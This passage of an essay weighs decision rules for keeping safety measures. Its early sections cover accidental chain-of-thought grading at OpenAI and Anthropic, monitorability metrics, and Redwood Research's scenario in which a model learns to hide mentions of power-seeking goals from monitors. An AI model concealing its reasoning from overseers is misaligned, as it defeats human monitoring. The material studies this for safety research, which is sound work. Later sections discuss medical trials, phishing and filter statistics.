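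OpenAI checked whether the graders' scores depended on access to the reasoning. Graders with access agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and is high when a monitor both catches the behaviour it is looking for and rarely raises a false alarm. OpenAI reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

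Finally, OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately trained on the chain of thought in various amounts. This training did not change the properties of the reasoning that the researchers examined. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

OpenAI kept the rule. In an announcement that its co-founder Brockman (2026) shared, the company admitted that it had accidentally done some grading, but it also wrote, "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL".

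### What OpenAI's data ruled out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. The data rule out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility, but they don't rule out a weak effect on the grader that adds up over a very long training run.

Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because of their instructions. The comparison could therefore have missed a grader that changed its score 1% of the time because of the reasoning. One per cent of 1.5% is 1.5 in 10,000 trajectories. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. That would leave up to 1.5 billion tokens on which the reasoning affected the reward, plausibly more than in almost any published study of how training damages monitorability. This argument assumes that the damage depends on the total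 amount of pressure, so that weak pressure on many trajectories does as much as strong pressure on a few. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but treats it as a commercial secret.

The monitorability score has a different limitation. Redwood Research describes a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward only in those. It learns to stop mentioning the goals, and nothing else about its reasoning changes. The score would stay the same, because it measures how well a monitor does on a fixed set of tasks. This is a failure of assay sensitivity. (The review gives the share of trajectories in this story as 1.5 in 10,000. Multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% gives 1.5 in 100,000, so this particular story involves a tenth as much training as the review implies.)

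Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident taught the models to suppress statements like these. It also estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern about deploying the models that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. If the news alone would have raised someone's estimate of the risk by 10 units, the evidence should reduce that increase to 2. The 80% is not the probability that the models are safe, and it isn't direct evidence of whether the rule is useful.

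OpenAI tested the effect of an accident that affected 1.5% of trajectories in one model. Without the rule, a company could let graders penalize reasoning throughout training. Even proof that the accident did no harm would be weak evidence about the effects of doing that, so the test gave little reason to revise the belief behind the rule. This makes step 2 of the argument unusually strong here.

Step 1 is easier to dispute. Redwood Research points out that models can learn unhelpful habits of reasoning in other ways, for example when developers train them on the outputs of earlier models, or when rewards for good-looking answers also affect the reasoning. These may well matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. If they have already made the chain of thought less informative, the rule protects less than OpenAI hopes.

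### Anthropic's larger breach

Evidence from another company followed three months later. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimates of how often its graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during training. The share of episodes was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. thezvi treats these figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had repeatedly believed it had fixed the problem and then found more cases.

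Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, the model with the highest share. It based this belief on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a monitor notices when a model secretly pursues a harmful side task. It did not find that the model's stated reasoning had become less faithful.

This supports the fear behind OpenAI's rule, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Mythos Preview differs from the other models in many ways besides its exposure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* was written when Anthropic still put the figure for Mythos Preview at around 8%. One contributor guesses there that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. The contributor thinks a likelier cause is that Anthropic's models don't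 separate reasoning from answers very sharply, so rewards for the answers shape both.

Someone who moderately believed in the rule at the start should still believe in it somewhat more after Anthropic's report. A developer that had dropped its own rule because it took OpenAI's result as proof that such grading is harmless would have had good reason to regret that decision by August.

### Pulse oximeters in surgery

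Anaesthetists had a similar argument in the 1990s about the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A lack of oxygen can injure the brain and heart, so an early warning ought to prevent some complications and deaths.

*Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with a total of 22,992 patients. Most were in a single Danish trial, which randomly assigned 20,802 people to surgery with or without an oximeter.

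| Outcome of the Danish trial | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| At least one complication after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly related to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |
| Median hospital stay | 5 days | 5 days |

The first row mostly reflects how much staff miss without an oximeter. Two much smaller trials, with 235 patients in total, measured every patient's oxygen continuously but normally hid one group's readings from staff. Patients had fewer episodes of low oxygen when staff could see the readings. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, puts the reduction at 33% to 67%.

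The device detected low oxygen, staff gave more oxygen in response, and patients spent less time short of it. But the patients did no better afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising oxygen from marginal to satisfactory levels probably makes no difference to outcomes, which contradicts what most anaesthetists believe.

A fifth trial, of 1,219 patients recovering from heart and chest surgery, had a similar result. Staff moved 8 of the 589 continuously monitored patients to intensive care because of lung problems, compared with 27 of the other 630. But the total numbers moved to intensive care for any reason, 40 and 53, did not differ significantly, and 14 patients died in each group.

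### Whether the oximeter trials were too weak

The Danish trial was a strong test of whether oximeters reduce complications in general. If the patients are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in complication rates runs from a reduction of about 0.2 percentage points to an increase of about 1.4. Anyone who had expected oximeters to prevent a tenth of all complications, a reduction of almost one percentage point, should have given up that belief.

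A reduction in rare disasters is harder to detect. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports a talk by Jakob Trier-Moller, one of the trial's leaders, who had calculated how many patients it would take to detect a 25% reduction with 90% power. It would take 500,000 for heart attacks after surgery, which occurred in 0.15% of patients, and more than a million for deaths to which anaesthesia contributed, which occurred in 0.034%.

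The trials may also have been unable to detect whether oximeters prevent disasters. Pedersen and colleagues note that the trials took place in Denmark and the United States, where standards of anaesthesia were high, and did not reproduce situations in which disaster was likely. An oximeter might help more where there are fewer trained staff to notice that a patient is turning blue.

The oximeter stayed standard. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, attribute this to professional standards, doctors' faith in the apparent value of monitoring, and some support from incident reports. They add that the extra cost per patient is minimal and the benefit may be too small for any feasible trial to detect. In the Danish trial, 18% of the anaesthetists said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt more secure with one.

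Much of the supporting evidence came from experts who looked back at accidents. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, an analysis of insurance claims, reviewers judged that an oximeter combined with a carbon dioxide monitor could have prevented 93% of the preventable mishaps. Such judgements are unreliable. Cooper describes an experiment in which 112 reviewers judged the care in 21 real cases, with the patient's injury described as either temporary or permanent. They were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate if they thought the injury was permanent. In related work, reviewers often disagreed about whether a monitor would have prevented a particular accident.

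There is still a decent case for the oximeter, but it is narrower than the original one. It depends on rare emergencies, such as a misplaced breathing tube, in which minutes matter and the mechanism is hard to doubt. The Danish trial undermined the belief that oximeters reduce complications in general, and a newer trial doesn't restore it. HealthDay's *Continuous postoperative monitoring reduces duration of oxygen desaturation* (2026) describes that newer trial, in which continuous monitoring on two hospital wards shortened the time patients spent with low oxygen. Earlier trials had already shown that monitoring improves oxygen levels, and this one adds further evidence.

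### Priors that suit their owners

The people who know most about a defence are usually the people who built it, and they have a strong motive to think it works. A critic could say that if a team may keep any defence it believes in, it is just keeping the defences it prefers and calling that preference a prior.

This is a serious worry, and writing the prior down only partly addresses it, because a team can write down a biased number. Checking the team's past predictions against test results helps more. If the team predicted an average reduction of 1.5 points for its last ten filters and large tests later found 0.4, the company should discount its next prediction. The company can also ask for a prior from someone who has nothing to gain from keeping or removing the filter. This rules out the manager whose budget pays for it, who could benefit from a prior of zero.

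Keeping the rule was not especially convenient for OpenAI, because the rule limits how it can train its models. It was more convenient for OpenAI to conclude that the accident had not damaged models it had already released. Redwood Research thought the analysis behind that conclusion should seem very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing information would support OpenAI, somewhat worse to one who ignores every claim OpenAI didn't back up, and "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, which is a good argument for getting outside review early.

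### How much data would change the decision

If supporters of a policy like this state their prior, anyone can calculate which results would reverse the decision. This answers another objection from critics, that no null result could ever overturn the policy because its supporters can always call the test too small. The objection does hold when the belief is vague. The next table shows this calculation for the two engineers, who keep the filter if their new estimate is above 0.2 points.

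| Prompts per arm | Harm rate without and with the filter | Sceptic's new estimate | Optimist's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% and 2% | 0.17, drop | 1.27, keep |
| 3,800 | 3% and 2% | 0.66, keep | 1.06, keep |
| 3,800 | 2.5% and 2.5% | 0, drop | 0.17, drop |

With 3,800 prompts per arm, either result would end the disagreement. The same two rates from only 500 prompts per arm would have raised the sceptic's estimate just above 0.2, enough for the sceptic to change sides. The optimist would have dropped the filter after finding equal rates in about 3,200 prompts per arm.

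The original test, with 400 prompts, was very unlikely to change the optimist's decision. With 12 harmful answers in the unfiltered arm, the filtered arm would have needed at least 22 to change it. If the optimist had done this calculation first, the team could have run a bigger test or none.

The calculation also shows when an engineer is being stubborn. Suppose a third engineer expects a reduction of 1.5 points with a standard deviation of only 0.1. This engineer would keep the filter until a test showed equal rates with about 317,000 prompts per arm. Colleagues can then reasonably ask for evidence that justifies so much confidence, beyond the engineer's sense that the effect is obvious.

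If a test with 3,800 prompts per arm shows no benefit, a team can still defend the filter by suggesting that it protects against a rare attack the test left out. This may be true, just as oximeters may help in rare emergencies. But it is a new claim and needs its own prior. That prior should usually have a smaller mean than the old one, because the filter would be preventing fewer harmful answers.

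The critics are right in practice about oximeters. A trial of a million patients could in principle change the policy, but Pedersen and colleagues found no randomized trials published after 2006 and doubted that anyone would run another large one. Many anaesthetists in rich countries will no longer work without an oximeter, so hardly anyone is left to put in the comparison group.

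## Requiring demonstrated benefit

The two engineers disagreed because they started from different beliefs, and a manager might reasonably ignore both. Under a stricter policy, the company uses a filter only if a test has shown that it works. The argument for this policy is that plausible measures often fail, and a company that adopts all of them will accumulate failures because nobody has much reason to remove them. These failed measures cost money and make people think the system is safer than it is, so whoever wants a measure should have to show that it works.

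The burden of useless mitigations can become large. Suppose a company runs ten useless filters that each cost a million dollars a month and wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests. Together they cost 10 million dollars a month and, if their mistakes are independent, block almost a tenth of legitimate requests.

The claim about failure matters most. If nine plausible filters in ten worked, adopting them all without testing would waste little.

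### Who must prove what, and how firmly

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The strict version of the policy places that burden on a filter's supporters whether they want to adopt the filter or keep it, so even a filter that has run for years must be removed if nobody can show that it helps.

The company must also decide how strong the evidence has to be. Statistical significance at the 5% level is the usual standard, but there are weaker ones. The table compares three standards for a test with 400 prompts per arm.

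| Standard | Measured reduction needed | Chance that a useless filter passes | Chance that a filter worth 1 point passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level | about 2.2 points | 2.5% | 15% |
| Significant at the 20% level, one-sided | about 0.9 points | 20% | 53% |
| Measured reduction above the break-even effect | more than 0.2 points | about 45% | almost 80% |

(A useless filter gives a significant result 5% of the time, but half of those results make it look harmful.)

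The company measured a reduction of 1.0 points, so its filter fails the usual standard and passes the other two. The weakest standard rejects only slightly more than half of useless filters.

### Drugs that suppressed a warning sign

Medicine provides a well-known warning against trusting a measure because it is plausible. People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these as a risk factor for sudden death and says doctors often treated them with drugs. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier studies of whether suppressing the extra beats helped patients were too small to be conclusive.

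The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to answer the question. According to Veeva's online record of the trial, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, doctors at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. They first gave each patient a drug to see whether the extra beats went away. Patients who responded then received a drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

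In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), was 63 deaths among the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5%), after an average of ten months. The 95% interval for the increase is about 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. The researchers kept testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, then stopped because of excess deaths.

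Everyone in the main comparison had already responded to treatment, so the drugs had the effect doctors wanted and still killed people. The harm was hard to spot without counting deaths, because non-fatal problems such as further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. A trial with only 100 patients per group would have had roughly a 30% chance of a significant result, and doctors who believed in the drugs could easily have dismissed a null result as too weak to change their minds.

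### How often established treatments fail

One disaster doesn't show how common failure is. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles from one leading medical journal and found 1,344 that assessed a medical practice. It counted an established practice as reversed when it turned out to be no better than a lesser treatment.

| | Articles | Practice did better | Practice did no better | Inconclusive |
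|---|---|---|---|---|
| New practices | 981 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Established practices | 363 | 38% | 40% | 22% |

We can't infer from the 40% figure that 40% of established medicine is useless, because researchers have more reason to test treatments they doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. The high success rate of new practices probably has a similar explanation, since successful new treatments are more likely than failed ones to appear in leading journals.

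A later study, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomized trials of established practices, or about 24%. But it counted a trial as negative if the treatment failed to show a statistically significant advantage, so some of the reversals may be null results from trials too small to detect a benefit. Reviews of the wider evidence confirmed 209 of the reversals, or 13% of the 1,644 trials, and were inconclusive for another 109. The researchers found no such review for the remaining 78.

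Treatments therefore fail often enough to make testing worthwhile, but we can't tell from these studies what share of plausible treatments work. Many treatments have never been adequately tested. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites a survey of systematic reviews in which the evidence neither supported nor refuted 49% of the treatments examined.

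### Phishing training in a hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In embedded training, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice. The idea is appealing because people get the lesson just after making the mistake.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this training among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Everyone received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked the link in an email.

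Across the ten emails, the control group clicked about 14% of the time on average, and the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less. After adjusting for differences such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimate that training cut the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked in a fake message about resetting an Outlook password, compared with 31% in one about vacation policy.

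The training probably did so little because staff ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive version had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left it unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Earlier studies that found larger benefits often used laboratory volunteers, who had agreed to spend time on the material.

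Embedded training would pass a requirement for statistical significance, yet Ho and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to be worth its considerable cost. One of their reasons, that persuasive emails raise click rates much more than training lowers them, is weak because the hospital can't choose what attackers send. It needs to compare the clicks that training prevents with what training costs. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could get past the hospital's filter. If staff responded to them as they did to the fake ones, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would prevent about 255 clicks a month. That might well be worth paying for if clicks often led to serious breaches.

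Other trials are less favourable. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that embedded training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up by the same group found a slight benefit, but no greater than that of emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests.

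Ho and colleagues also studied the hospital's compulsory annual security training, but had no untrained group for comparison. Staff who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had completed it long before. Either the training had no effect on clicking, or its effect lasted all year without fading. The first explanation is more likely, because earlier studies found that people forget such lessons within months, but the second remains possible.

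### Compulsory password changes

For decades, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months to lock out any intruder who had learned an old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested how well this works on the password histories of more than 7,700 closed university accounts. Knowing the old password, they could guess the next one in fewer than five attempts for 17% of accounts. An attacker who also had a stolen file of scrambled passwords could check far more guesses and find the next password for 41% of accounts in under three seconds each. People had often just changed a digit or swapped a letter for a similar symbol.

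These results damaged the rule's reputation, but they don't show that it was useless. An intruder limited to a few guesses with this method would have lost access to 83% of the accounts. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter could also study only accounts for which they had cracked an old password, and those accounts probably had weaker passwords than most.

Nobody had measured the most important effects of password policies. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Paper* (2012) complained that there were no data on how often intruders broke into organisations with different policies. *Time to rethink mandatory password changes* (2016), a post from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes evidence that people who expect to change their passwords choose weaker ones. It also acknowledges that there was still no controlled study of how mandatory changes affect behaviour.

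In 2017, the US standards agency NIST advised organisations not to require periodic password changes. Paul Grassi, a main author of that guidance, said that expiry and rules about which characters to use "did little for security, while absolutely harming user experience" (Strom, 2017). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) goes further and forbids periodic changes for anyone following the standard, but it still requires a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. NIST thus dropped a requirement that annoyed users and had never been shown to help, while keeping the one with the clearest purpose.

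### Harmful, weak and unproven measures

People who argue for strict proof often list cases like these together, although the evidence differs a great deal between them.

| What the evidence shows | Example | What a team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The measure does harm | Encainide and flecainide after a heart attack | Stop using it for that purpose |
| The measure has a small benefit | Embedded phishing training in the hospital trial | Keep it only if the benefit is worth the cost |
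| Nobody has shown that it helps | Compulsory password changes, annual security training | The decision depends on who bears the burden of proof |

The company's filter belongs in the last row. The drug trial is a good argument for testing measures, but a weaker one for dropping a measure after an inconclusive test. The three policies differ only when the evidence is inconclusive, and all of them would have required doctors to stop giving the drugs once they knew the death counts.

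The reversal studies also blur this distinction when they count a failure to show superiority as a negative result. Even so, they are evidence that experts' confidence in a measure is an unreliable guide to whether it works. AI developers have further reason to believe this because many published defences failed against adaptive attacks.

### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

The drug trial gave a clear result because 3.5% of patients on placebo died within months, and the phishing trial did because untrained staff clicked so often. Many of the harms that worry AI developers are much rarer. If a filter halves a harm that occurs once in a million requests, a trial needs about 47 million prompts per arm to detect the effect with 80% power. No company is likely to run that trial, so requiring it would effectively ban the filter, however good it is. Some of the worst harms are also among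 the rarest, so the requirement would block defences against them first.

Supporters of the policy can reply that companies often give up on large tests too easily. Several companies that use the same filter could pool their data, and automated testing keeps getting cheaper. Both help with moderately rare harms, but pooling ten tests of 3,800 prompts per arm would still fall far short of 47 million.

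They can also limit the demand to measures that a team could realistically test. Prasad and Ioannidis suggest starting with practices that have the weakest evidence and cost the most, where a trial costs far less than continuing the practice. A filter that costs $12 million a year is a good candidate if a decent test costs $100,000. This is sensible, but it abandons the simple rule that nothing stays without proof, so the company needs another way to decide about the measures it can't test.

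### What the 5% threshold assumes

With 400 prompts per arm, the usual standard rejects nearly all useless filters, but also most filters that work. A critic can fairly say that this standard treats running a needless filter as worse than failing to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether the policy still makes sense depends on how many filters work. Suppose a share q of the company's candidate filters cut harm by 1 point and the rest do nothing. As before, missing a filter that works loses 4 million dollars a month, and running a useless one wastes 1 million. Requiring significance then beats adopting every filter if

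q × (1 − power) × 4 < (1 − q) × 0.975 × 1

The left side is the average loss from rejecting filters that work, and the right side is the average saving from rejecting useless ones. The table gives the highest share of working filters at which the policy is still better than adopting every filter. The last column weights each harmful answer a hundred times as heavily. The comparison does not include the cost of testing.

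| Prompts per arm | $500 per harmful answer | $50,000 per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 3,800 | 55% | 1% |

With 400 prompts, the company should require a statistically significant result only if fewer than about a fifth of its filters work, whereas with 3,800 prompts the requirement makes sense even if half of them work. Loosening the significance standard helps much less than enlarging the test, because using the one-sided 20% level with 400 prompts raises the 22% only to 30%. For very serious harms, almost any chance that a filter works justifies adopting it.

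A strict threshold also makes the company overestimate the filters it adopts, because small tests overstate the effects they detect. Filters that truly cut harm by 1 point and reach significance with 400 prompts will show an average reduction of about 2.7 points. The company might then decide that it doesn't need other defences, which is the false assurance the policy was supposed to prevent. The company can correct the overestimate by testing each adopted filter again on new prompts and using only the second result to estimate the benefit.

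### The trouble with proxies

A team that can't measure a rare harm can often measure something more common that usually accompanies it. For example, it could count how often a model reveals any step of a dangerous procedure, rather than the whole procedure. Medical researchers call this a surrogate measure. Using one makes the policy far more practical, but the arrhythmia trial shows how badly a surrogate can mislead.

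A measure can change the final outcome through the surrogate or in some other way:

total effect on harm = effect through the surrogate + effect by other routes

The extra heartbeats predicted death, but this didn't prove that suppressing them would save anyone, so the benefit of suppressing them may have been small. The drugs also did enough harm in other ways to raise the number of deaths. Echt and colleagues still didn't know how the drugs did this when they published their results.

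A filter could fail in the same way. Suppose the company's filter prevents 10,000 harmful answers a month, avoiding 5 million dollars of harm, but also refuses 50,000 urgent requests for safety advice. If a quarter of those refusals cause 500 dollars of harm each, the filter causes 6.25 million dollars of harm, even though the attack success rate still clearly improves.

Every test in the running example therefore measures a surrogate, harmful answers to test prompts, in place of harm to people. The phishing trial also used a surrogate. It counted clicks, although Ho and colleagues note that not everyone who clicks would enter a password.

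Some surrogates are much safer to rely on than others. If the harm is a leaked password, counting leaked passwords in a test comes very close to measuring the harm itself. A surrogate is also easier to trust if earlier interventions that improved it also improved the real outcome, and if the team has separately checked for side effects. Pulse oximeters show the risk of relying on a surrogate, because they reliably improved patients' oxygen levels without a clear benefit to their health.

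When the only evidence of benefit is a surrogate measure, a regulator can allow limited use while someone collects better evidence. The best support for demanding proof before wide adoption probably comes from a case that Prasad and Ioannidis describe. In 2005, US regulators allowed a device for propping open narrowed arteries in the brain, on preliminary evidence that it widened the arteries. The agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme, decided in 2006 to pay for the device only within a randomized trial. In 2011 the trial found that 14.7% of patients who had the procedure suffered a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those who received only medical treatment. Because of the payment rule, only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then.

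### Measures already in place

Removing a measure tends to be harder than refusing to adopt it. *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 9*, a study of how hospitals stop using treatments, reports that evidence for removing a treatment must be more persuasive than evidence for introducing a new one. People want evidence both that the treatment doesn't help and that withdrawing it does no harm. Yet there is usually less evidence for removal, partly because trials of accepted practice meet resistance and ethical objections.

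Good evidence that a practice has no benefit may not be enough to end it. Prasad and Ioannidis describe a 2007 trial in which routinely widening narrowed heart arteries, usually with stents, was no better than starting with medication for people with stable chest pain. The procedure became 13% less common in the following month, but its use had recovered by 2010. Hospitals also kept requiring gowns and gloves for contact with patients who carried resistant bacteria after two randomized trials found no benefit. Some defenders argued that hospitals should drop the requirement only if the precautions proved harmful.

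A reasonable argument supports keeping existing measures by default. The writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it, and advised finding out first why someone put it there. Similarly, a safety filter may be a response to an incident that the current team has never heard of.

This is an argument for investigating a measure before removing it, not for keeping it forever. With password expiration, the investigation helped those who wanted to drop the rule. EDUCAUSE Review's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) traces the rule to an old estimate that an average computer needed 90 days to crack a password. Once people knew this, they could see that faster computers had made the reasoning obsolete. Similarly, if the company finds that its filter was a response to attacks on a model it retired years ago, it has a reason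 to remove the filter.

Critics of the default suspect that it reflects status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements just because they exist. The team can check for this with the reversal test, by asking whether it would add the filter today if it didn't already have it. If the answer is no, the team needs a reason to keep the filter that applies only to removal. The cost of removal could be such a reason, but it is often small. If the filter was useless and removing it took 2 million dollars of engineering work, the company would recover the money within two months.

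The same check applies to people who refuse new measures. A team that won't add a filter without proof should ask whether it would remove that filter if it were already running. If it would neither add nor remove the filter, its decision depends on whether the filter is already in place, and it should be able to explain why that matters.

Organisations also make the opposite mistake of dropping programmes that work. *So what?*, a review of research on putting evidence into practice, reports that almost 40% of evidence-based programmes in US state health departments end when they should continue. Requiring teams to demonstrate the benefit of every existing measure would probably make this worse, because they would have to keep testing defences that already work, and each small test would have a high chance of missing the benefit.

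## Weighing known costs against an unmeasured benefit

A company that can neither trust its engineers' beliefs outright nor wait for proof can still estimate what the filter is worth. Under this policy, it keeps the filter if the harm it expects to prevent is worth more than the filter costs, whether or not a test has found a significant effect:

expected net gain = requests × expected reduction × cost per harmful answer − cost of the filter

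If the company expects a reduction of 1 percentage point, the gain is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 500 − 1,000,000 = 4 million dollars a month. The gain is positive whenever the expected reduction is above the break-even effect of 0.2 points.

The expected reduction is the average of the filter's possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the filter cuts harm by 3 points and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The average is 0.3 points, so the company should keep the filter and expect to gain half a million dollars a month, even though it will probably waste its money. This reasoning makes more sense for a company that makes many such decisions, because a few large gains will cover the frequent small losses. *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation* lists this pooling of risks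 as one way in which decision theory differs from evidence-based medicine, which doesn't take other projects into account.

### The irrelevance of inference

Health economists have defended this rule for decades. The classic paper is Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, which opposes using significance tests to decide which treatments to fund. A blog post, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), summarises the reasoning, which has four steps:

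1. A health service has to choose one of the treatments now. If it turns down the new one, patients get the old one, so refusing is also a choice.
2. It wants as much health as possible from a limited budget.
3. A loss counts the same whichever mistake causes it, and it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice.
4. The health service should therefore choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference isn't significant.

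The net benefit of switching treatments is

K × (difference in effect) − (difference in cost)

where K is what the health service will pay for one unit of health. For the filter, K is 500 dollars and the effect is the number of harmful answers prevented.

A significance test limits how often people see a difference where none exists. But *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* points out that if two treatments have the same net benefit, it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The company's test is slightly different because it compares harm rates and leaves out the filter's cost. A filter with no effect on harm still wastes a million dollars a month. Keeping the filter and removing it are equally good choices if it reduces the harm rate by 0.2 points.

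Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, argue that uncertainty matters only when deciding whether to collect more evidence, and not when choosing a treatment. Their example is donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main trial lasted 24 weeks, but the drug's value depended heavily on how long its effect would last, so they used estimates from 13 clinical experts, which gave an average of 78 weeks with a standard deviation of 47. A health service that refused to use such estimates would still have had to decide whether to pay for the drug.

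They also argue that demanding the same standard of evidence for every treatment can't be efficient, because treatments differ in how many patients could benefit and in how much further research would cost. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* gives an example of the two approaches leading to different conclusions. It examines what would have happened if a completed trial of a treatment that improved health and saved money had included fewer patients. A null result became more likely as the trial shrank, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment hardly changed.

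Claxton's first premise clearly holds for the filter, which will be either on or off next month. The others are easier to dispute.

### Noisy estimates

The rule works only if the expected reduction is a sensible estimate, and the difference measured in a small test often isn't one. If the company tested 20 useless filters with 400 prompts per arm, about nine would show a reduction above the break-even effect. The best would show a reduction of about 2 points and appear to be worth 9 million dollars a month.

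Researchers who evaluate medical prediction models have the same problem. *Decision curve analysis* warns that a model with poor statistical support can easily appear to have a favourable net benefit. It recommends significance tests to help decide which options are worth comparing, but warns that careless testing of net benefit itself would require impractically large samples.

A better remedy is to combine the measured difference with what the company knew beforehand. The table compares four rules for a company where half the candidate filters are useless and the other half are worth 1 point each. As before, dropping a working filter loses 4 million dollars a month and keeping a useless one wastes 1 million. The figures leave out the cost of testing.

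| Keep the filter if | Average loss per filter per month, 400 prompts per arm | The same, 3,800 prompts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| The reduction is significant at the 5% level | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |
| The measured reduction is above 0.2 points | $0.7 million | $0.17 million |
| Always | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| The expected reduction, given the test and the prior, is above 0.2 points | just under $0.5 million | $0.15 million |

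With 400 prompts per arm, a company that treated the measured difference as the true effect would do worse than one that never tested. Claxton's argument supports only the last rule, because the measured difference alone is not the expected reduction. That rule needs a prior, so the sceptic and the optimist will still disagree whenever their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even effect.

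A prior corrects only for noise, so if the team's attacks are easier to stop than real ones, the company has to lower its estimate separately.

### Rules that attract bad proposals

Claxton's argument is about a single choice between treatments that already exist. A regulator also has to consider which products its rule will attract.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a drug company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and has to pay for a trial. A useless drug passes a significance test with a probability equal to the significance level, so its maker can expect to earn that probability times the value of approval. If this is less than the cost of the trial, the maker won't bother. The regulator can therefore keep out bad proposals by setting

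significance level = cost of the trial ÷ value of approval

Tetenov calculates a significance level of about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. This is looser than the usual 5%.

The standard could be much stricter for a filter from an outside vendor. Suppose the vendor would earn 12 million dollars from a one-year contract, and a test costs it 100,000 dollars. The significance level should be about 0.8%. If the company instead accepted any filter with a measured reduction above 0.2 points, a vendor with a useless filter would have about a 45% chance of winning the contract. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) similarly finds that a lower standard of evidence encourages companies to run more trials of products that are less likely to work. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), a good threshold also discourages p-hacking,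 in which researchers keep looking until they find a significant result, but only to the extent that collecting data is expensive. Automated tests of AI systems are often cheap, so a vendor could run several and submit the best result.

This is a good reason not to apply the expected-value rule to a vendor's own figures. It matters less for figures from an in-house team that gains little if the company adopts its filter. The company can also reduce the problem by running the test itself on prompts the vendor hasn't seen.

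### Choices that are costly to reverse

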